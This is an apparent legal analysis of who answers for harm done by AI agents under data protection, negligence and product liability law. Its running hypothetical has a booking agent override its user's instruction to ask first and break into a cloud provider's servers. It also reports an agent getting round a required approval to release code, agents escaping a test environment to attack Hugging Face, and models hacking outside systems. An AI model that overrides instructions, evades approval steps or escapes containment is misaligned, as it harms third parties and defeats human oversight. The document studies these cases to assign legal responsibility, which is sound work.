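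The Cripps response proposes a "minority controller" for minor suppliers of generative AI. It estimates that 10 to 20 or more organisations may stand between the development and deployment of a popular model, and some contributors thought even this too low. If all of them were joint controllers, they could hardly inform everyone whose data they used, or erase the data on request. A minority controller would have a position between controller and processor:

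- It would not have to meet every duty concerning people's rights, but would have to respect the essence of the GDPR's basic principles.
- It would remain responsible for its own acts and omissions concerning data within its control. Its purpose could simply form part of the purpose of the whole system.
- It might receive a new legal basis for processing personal data in order to develop an AI system.
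- In return, it would report more to the ICO, which would publish the information in a register showing what each supplier does.
- It would have a defence to the standard sanctions if it had relied on the compliance work of a generative AI provider or a deployer.
- The status would not be open to generative AI providers, or to deployers whose services have significant legal effects on people, such as health services.

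The register is the best part of this proposal because it would show victims and authorities who supplied what, which a chain of private contracts does not. The defence is more troubling because it refers to the whole chapter of the GDPR that contains the right to compensation, so it might also defeat a victim's claim against a careless supplier. Lawmakers could avoid this by limiting the defence to fines. They could also relieve small suppliers of paperwork without the new legal basis, which would let those suppliers process more data than they otherwise could.

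A new category would not end arguments about classification either. A company that fine-tunes somebody else's model might call itself a minority controller, while an authority regards it as a provider. The ICO's *Allocating controllership across the generative AI supply chain* records that five of the consultation's survey respondents, or 71 per cent, agreed with the regulator's initial analysis, but that group is too small to show what the industry wants. The regulator could be more lenient with small suppliers, as the response also suggests, but only legislation could create the new status.

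### What changes when the chain is an agent's?

Of the technologies studied earlier, voice assistants are the closest to AI agents. In *A Matter of (Joint) control?*, Van Mil and Quintais (2022) studied Google Assistant and found the rules on joint control "overreaching" and difficult to apply. Their analysis of who controls other people's data also covers the third-party developers whose services connect to the assistant. They end by asking whether the framework is desirable and fit for the future. An agent makes the rules even harder to apply because it can select new services while it works.

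Uncertainty therefore becomes a more serious objection. If a tool provider's role can change from one call to the next, no lawyer can analyze it carefully before each call. Controllers would also find it harder to make an arrangement with each other. Chen and colleagues thought this highly difficult for open-source developers, who at least contribute to the same project. An agent and a server it discovers while running may share only a connection standard.

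The imbalance of power also grows. Almost all the agents that Staufer and colleagues surveyed relied on models from three developers, so an orchestrator that dislikes one developer's terms has few alternatives. Deployers are one step further removed from the developer and often have no contract with it.

Bobek's fear that nobody will act is a serious concern for agents. The developer may expect the orchestrator to block a dangerous action, while the orchestrator's provider expects the model to refuse it. In the PocketOS case, any of several businesses could have prevented the deletion, but none did. Yet a party with partial influence over an agent can often do a great deal. Railway later extended its 48-hour delay without needing anyone else's agreement, and the change protected all its customers.

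For the same reason, the complaint about powerless parties is weaker for orchestrators and larger tool providers, which can change permissions or access controls for thousands of customers in one update. It remains strong for the author of a small free tool. Chen and colleagues propose distinguishing these parties by the kind of control each has, as well as the amount, and matching each party's duties to that kind. Their four kinds of control come from the smart home but correspond roughly to the roles in an agent. The duties in the last column have been adapted for agents.

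| Kind of control | In a smart home | In an agent | A duty that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schematic: how components exchange data | System developer | Orchestrator | Block transfers between tools that nobody authorised |
| Input: which data enter the system | Device manufacturer | Tool provider | Collect and return no more than the task needs |
| Interpretative: how data become decisions | App or driver developer | Model developer | Train the model not to use credentials it finds by accident |
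| Operational: which functions are switched on | Householder | Deployer, or the user | Enable only the tools and data that the work requires |

Agents strengthen the objection that the doctrine has no stopping point, because an agent involves more companies than a website with a button, and many of them have a commercial interest in the data. But agents also make it riskier to narrow the test. If Fashion ID had not been a controller, Facebook could still have been held responsible for the data it received. When an agent opens strangers' documents on its own initiative, a test that required decisive influence over that particular step might leave the strangers with no controller to hold responsible. It would be safer to keep the orchestrator and deployer within the doctrine for the permissions they set in advance, and to exclude tool makers that neither keep the data nor use them for their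 own purposes.

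## Who answers for harms that data protection law does not cover?

When the agent broke into cloud provider Z's servers in the midnight booking, it exposed other customers' documents and kept Z's service offline for longer. The customers may have claims under the GDPR. Z lost business during the extra downtime, but it would have lost that business even if its servers had held no personal data, so joint control does not help Z recover the money.

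Contract law is unlikely to help either, because a contract normally binds only the parties to it. Z has never dealt with Company Y, the model developer or the maker of the browser tool. Alice has presumably accepted Z's terms, since Z hosts her document, but she could probably not pay for a cloud provider's lost business. In common law countries such as Singapore and England, Z would probably sue in negligence instead.

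IMDA's working group worked through each step of such a claim, mainly under Singapore law. Most members thought that existing law could deal with many cases involving agents, although courts might have to adapt it. They also expected claimants to have serious practical difficulty proving a case.

### Did anyone owe Z a duty of care?

In Singapore, Z would have to show that harm to it was reasonably foreseeable and that its relationship with the defendant was close enough (legally, "proximity"). Even then, a court can reject or narrow the duty for policy reasons.

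The group generally agreed that carelessness by any of the agent's suppliers could foreseeably harm Z and its customers. Proximity was harder to establish, because Y may have been best placed to prevent the break-in but had no dealings with Z, and a duty to Z might amount to a duty to everyone. One possible answer was that companies release agents for use at scale and already have to patch security flaws that could harm strangers. Some members also argued that control itself creates proximity, because a party that decides how an agent operates ought to consider who could be harmed.

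Neither argument sets a clear limit, but Z has a better case than its customers. Alice gave the agent a link to Z's service, and Y designed the agent to use such links, so the companies that host users' files are a fairly definite group. Y had no comparable connection with the people whose documents happened to be on the same servers.

The kind of loss also matters in some countries. English courts rarely allow a negligence claim for purely financial loss, such as missed business, unless the defendant took on some responsibility towards the claimant. Singapore's courts apply the same basic test to financial loss as to physical damage.

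Y's terms warned that the agent might act unexpectedly and made the user responsible. IMDA's group thought a disclaimer could help show that Y owed no duty, or a narrower one. This argument is more persuasive against Alice, who accepted the terms, than against Z, which had no reason to read them. The group also worried that suppliers might all disclaim responsibility and leave the user with all the risk. Singapore and some other countries have laws that restrict such terms.

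### What would reasonable care have required?

If a duty existed, Z would have to show that the defendant fell below the standard of care. The group first considered what each party could control, then asked what a careful party would have done with that control. The table summarizes the group's answers.

| Party | What it controlled | What reasonable care could have required |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, safety evaluations, built-in guardrails and the model's intended uses | Train the model to follow users' instructions, build in guardrails against illegal or harmful acts, and disclose remaining weaknesses |
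| Tool provider | The tool's code, security and access controls | Make the tool work correctly, and possibly block websites known to be harmful |
| Orchestrator (Y) | Standing instructions, choice of tools, task sequences and approval points | Test whether the agent follows instructions and avoids illegal acts, add safeguards if it does not, provide for human oversight, and disclose remaining risks |
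| User (Alice) | The goal, her own limits, monitoring and approvals | Tell the agent to ask before sensitive steps, and monitor it as far as a non-technical user reasonably can |
| Cloud provider Z | Its own systems, but little of the agent | Take standard security measures, and possibly guard against agents in particular |
| Z's customers | Where they stored their documents | Nothing further |

An annex to IMDA's paper suggests that a deployer, such as the booking firm in the variant, might be at fault if it used the agent for an unsuitable task or failed to test and monitor it.

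Y looks the most exposed to liability. Alice's safeguard was only an instruction in a prompt, which the model could disregard. Y could have written its software to stop and wait for her whenever the model identified a high-impact step, as the model did here. If Y never tested how the agent would handle an obstacle while the user was asleep, Z would have a straightforward argument that Y was careless.

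Y could reply that it is hard to say how many safeguards are reasonable. People buy agents to avoid having to approve every step. Approval requirements can also fail. A member of the group described a real incident in which an agent had fixed a bug in a company's software, and the head of engineering was supposed to authorise the change before it went live. He was off work in another time zone, so the agent found a way around the requirement and released the fix itself.

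The maker of the browser tool is much harder to fault. Its tool worked correctly, and no unauthorised person used it. Z would have to argue that a careful provider would have added safeguards against hacking. IMDA's group thought this might depend on the method of hacking. If the agent had gone through a website already known to be harmful, the provider could have blocked that site. Otherwise, the tool received a series of clicks and keystrokes, many of which probably looked like ordinary browsing.

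A tool provider is easier to fault if its tool performs one dangerous operation that the provider can recognise. Railway already delayed volume deletions on its website, so it is easier to argue that it should have delayed them in its API too, though a court might not have agreed.

For Alice, the group proposed the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user", because Y sold a general-purpose agent to the public. She repeated her safeguard with every new task. She did not watch the agent at midnight, but a duty to watch it constantly would defeat the purpose of having an agent and would become more demanding as agents took on more tasks.

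If Z had neglected its own security, a court could reduce its compensation for contributory negligence, and its customers might have a claim against it. The group assumed that Z had taken standard measures, but asked whether companies whose systems agents use should do more, such as using CAPTCHA tests to keep agents out. It thought the answer might change as agents become more common.

Members disagreed about how much to expect of the model developer. Some would limit its duties to general risks, such as false outputs, data leaks and vulnerability to malicious prompts, because it cannot anticipate every use of its model. They would expect more specific precautions from the deployer. Others replied that the developer has the most control over the base model, so it should build in strong safeguards and warn the companies that use it. On either view, the developer's duties would cover a model's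 tendency to break into computers when something blocks a task, because that tendency would be dangerous in almost any use.

### Was the break-in foreseeable?

Z must also show that the careless act caused its loss. The agent's reasoning log suggests that the model overrode Alice's instruction rather than missed it, so a better-worded prompt would probably not have prevented the loss, though a hard stop in Y's software might have. But the log is not a reliable record of why the model acted as it did, and the behaviour may have resulted from a combination of training, Y's design and Alice's instructions.

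Even a loss that the defendant caused can be too remote to recover. The defendant is liable only for types of harm that were reasonably foreseeable when it was careless, though it need not have foreseen how the harm would occur. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a 1963 British case that Singapore's courts have followed, workers left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole. A boy knocked one in, and an explosion burned him. The workers' employer was liable because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving the lamps there, even though an explosion was not.

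IMDA's paper applies the distinction to a trading agent that steals from other users' accounts. The company deploying it might not foresee theft, but would foresee that the agent could lose people money through bad trades. On this view, when an agent behaves surprisingly, usually only the manner of harm is unforeseen, and that does not excuse anyone.

The result depends heavily on how a court describes the type of harm. If the court describes it as "financial loss to an online service that the agent uses", Z's loss was foreseeable, because a faulty agent could easily overload such a service with requests. If the court describes it as "loss from a criminal break-in", Y has a better defence. The group thought it arguable that hacking a cloud provider was an abnormal and disproportionate escalation for an assistant that books restaurants.

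Other members answered that everyone in the industry knows agents behave unpredictably, so a company that chooses to give an agent more autonomy might be taken to have accepted the risk. This argument is too broad, because it would make every possible consequence foreseeable. The group recognised that foreseeability would remain a problem unless a claimant could point to a defined type of harm.

Claimants can now cite a real attack as evidence that a break-in by an agent is foreseeable. The group held its discussions between March and May 2026, before agents running on OpenAI's experimental models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. Courts judge foreseeability at the time of the careless act, so a business that released an agent in 2024 could argue with some justification that a break-in was far-fetched. That argument will be much harder to make for a business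 that releases an agent now without testing how it responds when it cannot reach a file.

### What if everyone was careful?

The group worried most that the agent might break in even if every party took reasonable care. Guardrails have limits, especially in general-purpose agents, and negligence law does not require perfection. Z would then bear its own loss although it had done nothing wrong, and its customers would bear theirs unless another law covered them.

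Some members compared an agent's unexpected behaviour with the escaping water in *Rylands v Fletcher*, where liability did not depend on carelessness. Courts generally apply that rule only to "dangerous things", and other members hesitated to call agents that. The group also discussed making an agent's suppliers share strict liability, but did not agree on whether this would be suitable.

It left open who should bear such losses, but suggested considering how well each company disclosed the agent's limitations, whether those who benefit most from the agent also carry the risk, and whether relying on the agent for the task was reasonable. None of these factors supports leaving the whole loss with Z, which received no disclosure and did not choose the agent. Z may have gained slightly from having customers who use agents, but much less than Y did.

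### The business that puts the agent to work

Several authorities have taken a simpler approach, in which a business answers for the agents it uses. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority states this most clearly in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026). A business is responsible for its agent's conduct towards customers just as it is for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A business that buys an agent without checking whether the supplier trained it to comply with consumer law may break the law. The maximum fine is 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, and the business may also have to compensate consumers.

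In the variant, this rule would make the booking firm answerable if the agent misled Alice about the price of a class or ignored her right to cancel. She would not have to find out whether the model or Y's software was at fault. The rule does not help Z, because Z is not the firm's customer and its complaint is not about consumer law.

Outside consumer law, the comparison with an employee is less reliable. Under the English rule of vicarious liability, an employer is liable for an employee's wrongful act if the act is closely connected with the job, even if the employer was careful. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that issues statements on how English law applies to new technology, published a draft on liability for AI harms in January 2026. It took the view that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system itself, because the system is not a legal person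 and cannot commit a wrong. Z would therefore have to prove that the booking firm was careless. If a human clerk had broken into Z's servers to complete a booking, Z might not have had to. A firm could reduce its liability by replacing the clerk with an agent, which is a good reason for courts or legislatures to extend the employer's rule to agents.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If Z sued in California, the model developer, Y and the booking firm could not use that defence.

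However, AB 316 does not determine which of them must pay. Each defendant can still argue that it did not cause the loss, that the loss was unforeseeable, or that another company was more at fault. Y could say that the model was badly trained, the developer could say that Y should have required Alice's approval, and both could blame the booking firm's choice of permissions. Z would have to prove its case against at least one of them.

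Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), takes a similar position. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, Ferguson said at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026 that nobody asks what to do about a tool that does what someone told it to do. He criticised companies for describing agents as if they were people, which he saw as an attempt to avoid liability for results the companies had caused. He did not want new legislation until existing product liability and consumer protection law had proved insufficient.

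Ferguson's comparison works well when an agent follows instructions, but in the midnight booking nobody told the agent to break in, and Alice had told it to ask first. His remark that audit trails "tell the real story" may be more useful there. Zweifel-Keegan concludes that companies will need detailed logs of who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied. Such logs might show that Y gave the agent far more access than a booking required. But Z could not sue under the FTC's statute, which the agency enforces itself.

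In the UK, the CMA, the Financial Conduct Authority, the ICO and the communications regulator Ofcom cooperate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). Their joint statement of 30 October 2026, which accompanies the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), sets out how existing law and regulation apply to personal AI agents. On 16 November the DRCF (2026) published a letter in which the four regulators told ministers what they expect of companies that bring such agents to market.

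Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, reads the letter as a warning to companies to approach regulators "early and openly" before they launch an agent. The regulators said some companies had done so, but complained that others had not been consistently early or open. Loosemore adds that no senior figure in the UK government appears to have published a position on agents that use public services on citizens' behalf, where a mistake could leave someone without a benefit or a permit.

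Saying that existing law applies to agents does not settle which supplier must comply with it. The law firm Wiggin quotes the DRCF as acknowledging that greater autonomy, opaque interactions between agents and cascading errors may make responsibility harder to establish. The deployer rule avoids part of this difficulty because a customer can identify the business she dealt with. It is also fair in most cases, since that business chose to use an agent and profits from it. But the rule can place the loss on a small firm that could not have detected the fault, and it does not by itself give the model developer a reason to correct the fault.

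### What did anyone know or intend?

Legal rules that depend on what a person knew or intended are particularly hard to apply to agents. The Singapore case *Quoine v B2C2* (2020) shows that this difficulty arises even with conventional software. Quoine, which ran a cryptocurrency exchange, had failed to update some security credentials, and this cut its system off from outside market prices. As a result, an algorithm belonging to the trader B2C2 sold Ethereum for Bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate.

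Quoine argued that the trades were not binding because they rested on a mistake. It had to show that B2C2 knew of the mistake, but no human at B2C2 had been watching the trades. The majority looked at what B2C2's programmer had known when he wrote the algorithm. He had not known of any such mistake, so the trades stood. A dissenting judge would have asked whether a reasonable trader who learned of the trades would have recognised an obvious error.

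The majority's approach suits an algorithm that follows fixed rules, because the programmer decided in advance what it would do. It is less suitable for an agent, which may do something that no programmer considered. A company could then benefit from not knowing what its agent might do. The dissenting approach avoids this problem, but IMDA's paper warns that it makes business less certain, because nobody knows which trades a court will later consider unreasonable. *Quoine* concerned contracts and one doctrine, so it is unclear whether Singapore's courts would follow either approach for AI agents.

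American hacking law raises a similar problem. Zweifel-Keegan reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is poorly suited to agents because it applies only when a person intentionally accesses a computer. Ohm accepted that agents do not act independently of the companies that create them. But Y did not intend the agent to enter Z's servers, and the agent cannot be prosecuted. Negligence is more useful to Z because it depends on what Y should have done, regardless of what Y intended.

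### When does liability reach the model developer?

OpenAI both developed the models and ran the agents involved in the Hugging Face attack. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the attack and similar incidents. According to Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. They should have remained inside OpenAI's research environment. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face reported the attack.

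The state is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, which covers conduct that interferes with the rights of the community. It has not sued in negligence. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Bonta wants the court to prohibit the practices, return money to those who lost it, and impose a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and gave investigators little beyond public material and redacted documents.

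These are still allegations. OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It also objected that California had singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The complaint about selective enforcement may be fair, but saying that every major laboratory has identified the problem weakens any argument that the attack was unforeseeable.

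Even if California wins, Hugging Face may not recover all its losses. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), which announced the suit, California Attorney General Bonta argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. But the Unfair Competition Law mainly lets a court return money that the defendant obtained from the victim. It does not provide ordinary damages for server repairs or lost business. Hugging Face would probably need its own claim for those losses, and negligence would be an obvious choice.

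Anthropic has also been involved in such incidents. It disclosed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that its Claude models had broken into real outside systems in four security tests. The instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Zweifel-Keegan reports that the FTC has opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for safety. According to Neely, the ICO's enquiries also concern agents that used unauthorised communication channels.

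Unlike Z, a victim of one of these tests would not have to work out which supplier to sue. A developer testing its own model has usually trained the model, built the software around it and decided what the agent is for, so it is model developer, orchestrator and deployer at once. The alleged failures are also familiar, such as a leaky test environment, poor monitoring and a mistaken network setting. A court could find these careless without deciding how a language model ought to behave.

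The developer of the model behind Company Y's agent, by contrast, did not run the agent or choose its tools, and it may not have known Y existed until Y opened an account. The case against OpenAI would help Z only a little against this developer, because Bonta bases it partly on OpenAI's removal of safeguards from experimental models. He accepts that OpenAI tries to reduce the risks of its public models by adding safeguards. Y's developer could say that it supplied a model with those safeguards in place.

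*When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, Just Security, 2 December 2026) argues that essential gaps in liability for agents remain, especially for model developers. The law described so far supports that conclusion. The CMA's rule applies to the business that deals with the customer. AB 316 stops developers from blaming the AI but gives Z no new claim against them. In negligence, Z would have to show that a developer it had never dealt with owed it a duty, and that the training or safeguards fell below a standard that no court has yet defined.

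Developers can also take some reassurance from the FTC's record. In 2024 Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. He objected to punishing a developer for other people's possible misuse of a general-purpose tool, and the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr in 2025 under his leadership. His recent comments are compatible with that position, since they concern companies whose own agents cause harm.

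Developers can still be liable in negligence. Suppose the developer's own tests had shown that the model sometimes breaks into servers when it cannot reach a file, and the developer sold the model to Y without correcting this or telling anyone. Y could not easily have discovered the tendency, and the harm would be exactly what the tests had revealed. Z's claim would then be about as strong as a claim against a developer can be. It would be much weaker if Y had ignored a clear warning from the developer. IMDA's group expected that developers might have more of the control over the most advanced agents, and recommended studying these agents separately.

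### Two meanings of control

Control matters in both data protection law and negligence, but in different ways. A company with the legal status of controller under data protection law owes a controller's duties however carefully it behaves. In negligence, control mostly helps to establish what a company could have done to prevent the harm, and even a company with a great deal of control is not liable if it used that control carefully.

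Purpose also matters much less in negligence than under the GDPR. The maker of the browser tool is only a processor under the GDPR, because it has no use of its own for Alice's details. That would not protect it from a negligence claim if it had left a serious security flaw in the tool. The model developer may also be a processor when it answers the agent's requests, yet it has more influence than anyone over whether the model respects a user's instructions.

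The booking firm, by contrast, is the clearest example of a controller, but Z would struggle to show that the firm had been careless if it bought a finished agent from Y, checked the test results and set sensible limits. A company with little influence can still be a controller, but it usually has to do less to avoid being negligent.

The two meanings would be closer if courts accepted the argument that control can itself create a duty of care. Even then, Z would have to prove that at least one company was at fault, either for misusing its control or for failing to use it. Z's customers, harmed by the same break-in, would have an easier case if a court found that Y and the booking firm were joint controllers of the customers' documents and had infringed the GDPR, because each company would then have to prove that it was in no way responsible for the damage.

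## When does the maker of a component answer for it?

In negligence, cloud provider Z has to prove that one of the agent's suppliers was careless. Under product liability law, a manufacturer has to pay if its product was unsafe and this caused the damage, however careful the manufacturer was. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, applies this strict liability to software and to the makers of components. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date corrected in May 2026 from 9 December.

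A 1985 directive still governs older products, and lawyers disagreed about whether it covered software. If Company Y had released its agent in the summer of 2026, that directive would apply unless Y later changed the agent so much that it counted as a new product. Suppose instead that Y releases it after the new date.

### Which losses count?

Only natural persons can claim under the directive, so Z has no claim because it is a company. Article 6 also limits the damage to three kinds:

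- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, except the defective product itself, a product damaged by its own defective component, and property used exclusively for work
- destruction or corruption of data that the victim does not use for professional purposes.

The preamble to the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) adds that purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. It also distinguishes leaked data from destroyed data. The strangers whose documents the agent exposed therefore cannot use the directive to recover what identity thieves took from them, though they keep their rights under the GDPR. PocketOS could not use it either, because it is a company and its database served its business.

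According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a firm that sells an agent under its own brand is strictly liable for harm to people, but not for money they lose. The paper contrasts this with JPMorgan, whose clients bear the losses from its AI agent. Agents mostly handle information and money, so excluding financial losses matters more for them than for kettles or cars.

Suppose that in the midnight booking, the agent also erases the only copy of a customer's family photographs while it is inside Z's servers. The customer, Maria, can claim the cost of restoring them and, if national law allows, compensation for her distress.

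### Who counts as a manufacturer?

Article 4 includes software in the definition of a product. Under the preamble, software counts whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Article 8 makes the manufacturer liable for the finished product, including any defective component that it built in or allowed someone else to build in. The maker of that component is liable too if the component made the product defective.

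A component can also be a "related service", a digital service that the product needs for one of its functions. The preamble's example is live traffic data for a navigation system. Internet access is not a related service, but a product that becomes unsafe when its connection fails may itself be defective. Y's agent similarly became dangerous when it could not reach a file.

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Warnings alone do not make an unsafe product safe, so telling users that the agent may take unexpected actions does little to protect Y. Under the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Article 15 prevents Y from using its terms to exclude liability to Maria.

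Y could still try the "development risk" defence in Article 11. Y would have to prove that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect, either when Y released the agent or while the agent remained under its control. The test is the most advanced knowledge available, not what Y knew. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so this defence would be difficult to make for an agent that Y released in December.

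| Party | Position under the directive | Would Maria have a claim against it? |
|---|---|---|
| Company Y (orchestrator) | Manufacturer of the agent | Probably |
| Model developer | Maker of a component | Only if the model itself was defective |
| Maker of the browser tool | Maker of a component | No, because the tool worked correctly |
| Booking firm (deployer) | Depends on branding and on where Y is based | Yes, if it counts as a manufacturer or importer |
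| Alice (user) | None | No |
| Cloud provider Z | Manufacturer of its own software | Only if that software was defective |

The model developer has two arguments. It could say that its model was not defective, but people can reasonably expect a model sold for use in agents not to break into a server to book a class. It could also rely on Article 11(1)(f), which protects a component maker if the product's defect is attributable to the product's design or to the manufacturer's instructions. In support, it could point out that Y's software carried out a step that the model had labelled as needing consent. This defence suits a case where the model was sound but Y connected it badly. It is less convincing if the model and Y's software were both unsafe, and courts have yet to decide how it applies in that situation.

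The booking firm counts as a manufacturer if it presents the agent as its own product, but is normally only a distributor if it keeps Y's name. Maria could sue it as a distributor only if no liable company in the EU could be identified and the firm failed to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of her request. But if Y were based outside the EU and the firm brought the agent onto the EU market, the firm would be liable as the importer.

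A business that buys an agent and uses it only in its own back office has none of these roles. Similarly, Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, considers that a tax adviser who drafts letters with ChatGPT does not become a manufacturer, although she is still liable for errors in them under other rules. The directive therefore does little to make deployers careful about the agents they buy.

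Article 2 excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a volunteer publishes a free calendar tool and Y builds it into a paid agent, Y, not the volunteer, answers for the tool's defects. A supplier that asks for personal data in return for its software is acting commercially, unless it uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

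### How does a victim prove a defect?

Maria must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But under Article 9 of the directive, once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order Y to disclose relevant evidence, such as the agent's logs and the results of Y's safety tests. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.

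Article 10 then tells the court when to presume what she has not fully proved:

- The court presumes a defect if the defendant withholds evidence it had to disclose, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect.
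- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, Maria need only show that the defect, the causal link or both are likely.

The defendant can rebut each presumption. The last one was written with cases like Maria's in mind. The preamble mentions machine learning, and a claimant does not have to explain how an AI system works to show that proof is too difficult.

These rules help her more against Y than against the model developer. Y is liable for defects in the components as well as in its own software, so she does not need to know which part failed. To hold the developer liable, she has to connect the damage to a defect in the model.

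### Who bears the loss?

Article 12 imposes joint and several liability, so if Y and the developer are both liable, Maria can claim her whole loss from either. Article 14 lets the one that paid seek recourse from the other, but leaves the details to national law.

Other people's mistakes, such as Alice's poor instruction or Z's weak security, do not reduce the compensation Y owes her. Her own fault can reduce it, for example if she carelessly failed to install an update that would have prevented the damage.

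Article 12(2) lets a small software supplier agree with the manufacturer that the manufacturer will not seek recourse from it. A supplier is small if it has fewer than 50 employees and a turnover or balance sheet of at most €10 million, counting partner and linked companies. If the browser tool had been defective and its maker had such an agreement with Y, Y could not recover from the toolmaker any money it paid Maria.

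This rule only partly answers the complaint that broad liability crushes small suppliers. Y has to agree to the waiver, and a large orchestrator may see no reason to. The waiver also does not bind Maria, so she could still claim her whole loss from the toolmaker.

### How far has the directive become national law?

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. With less than four months left, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve others had draft legislation and seven had taken first steps. The other five, Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain, had made no publicly known progress.

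Germany has since joined the first group. According to Januschewsky, its parliament passed the new law on 8 October and the official gazette published it on 27 October. Austria's justice ministry consulted on a draft until 12 November, but by 4 December the government had not sent a bill to parliament.

These delays matter because a victim normally cannot sue a private company directly under a directive. An Austrian court would have to interpret existing Austrian law in line with the directive as far as possible, but it could not apply the new articles themselves, so for a while Maria's rights may depend on which country she sues in.

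Some differences will last longer. States generally may not give more or less protection than the directive, but they may restrict the development risk defence. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence, so Y could not use it there. Finland and Sweden have also proposed less demanding wording for the presumption based on excessive difficulty, and it is unclear whether the directive allows this.

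### The directive that the Commission withdrew

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, but withdrew it in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. The directive would have made claims based on fault easier to prove. Under certain conditions, a court would have presumed that a defendant's fault caused what the AI system did. Companies could have claimed for any kind of damage that national law recognised, so the directive might have helped Z, which the Product Liability Directive leaves out.

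The European Parliament debated the subject again on 22 October 2026. Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules, and Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wanted the rules to cover testing and development too. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook.

In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) connects the renewed calls with recent incidents involving agents, some of which happened during testing. A manufacturer can avoid liability under the Product Liability Directive by proving that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. As Van Sparrentak rightly points out, a developer might use this defence for an experimental agent that escaped from a test.

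### The American rule for sound components

American product liability is mostly state law. Many state courts follow the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, the American Law Institute's 1998 summary of the law. Under section 5, a component's supplier is liable for harm from the finished product if the component itself was defective and the defect caused the harm. Even if the component was sound, the supplier is liable if it took a substantial part in integrating the component into the product's design, and the integration made the product defective and caused the harm.

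A supplier is usually not liable if its component was sound and it took no part in designing the finished product. Patients whose jaw implants had failed sued DuPont, which had sold the implants' manufacturer the Teflon inside them. In 1996, a federal appeals court rejected their claims because the Teflon was not defective in itself and the manufacturer had designed the implants. If suppliers were liable in such cases, DuPont would have had to study every product its customers made.

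Under this rule, the maker of the browser tool would not be liable for the break-in. If the model was sound, its developer would also not be liable for selling Y the same model it sells to everyone. The developer might be liable if its engineers had helped Y choose the agent's tools and approval points, but technical advice about the model alone would not be enough. The EU directive has no separate rule for this kind of participation, but a court might treat a developer that helped design the agent as one of its manufacturers.

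A federal court in Florida has considered the rule in a case about a language model. In *Garcia v Character Technologies*, a mother sued Google and the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI after her son died. In May 2025 the judge allowed her to pursue Google as a component maker, on the allegation that it had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. The parties later agreed to settle, so the court never decided whether the allegation was true. American courts also have not settled whether software is always a product. Product liability there generally excludes purely financial loss, so Z would face much the same obstacle as in Europe.

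### Is a general-purpose model a raw material?

American law is most lenient towards suppliers of basic raw materials. Gravel, for example, can be contaminated but not badly designed, and the builder decides whether it suits a particular road. A model developer might compare itself to a gravel supplier because customers use its model for thousands of purposes the developer did not choose.

*AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025) applies the American law on components and raw materials to AI. It divides an AI system's life into programming, fine-tuning and implementation, and proposes several factors for deciding who should be liable:

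- the relative expertise of the companies involved
- the stage at which safety measures would be most efficient
- the context in which someone deploys the system
- whether a component's supplier should have foreseen the particular use and risk
- how far each company took part in the outcome that caused harm.

The comparison with gravel fails on the first two factors. The developer knows far more about its model than its customers do, and it can correct a dangerous tendency once for everyone, whereas each orchestrator would have to work around it separately. The model is more like a sealed engine controller that a carmaker buys from a specialist. The raw-material argument is stronger when the harm depends on a use that the developer had no reason to expect.

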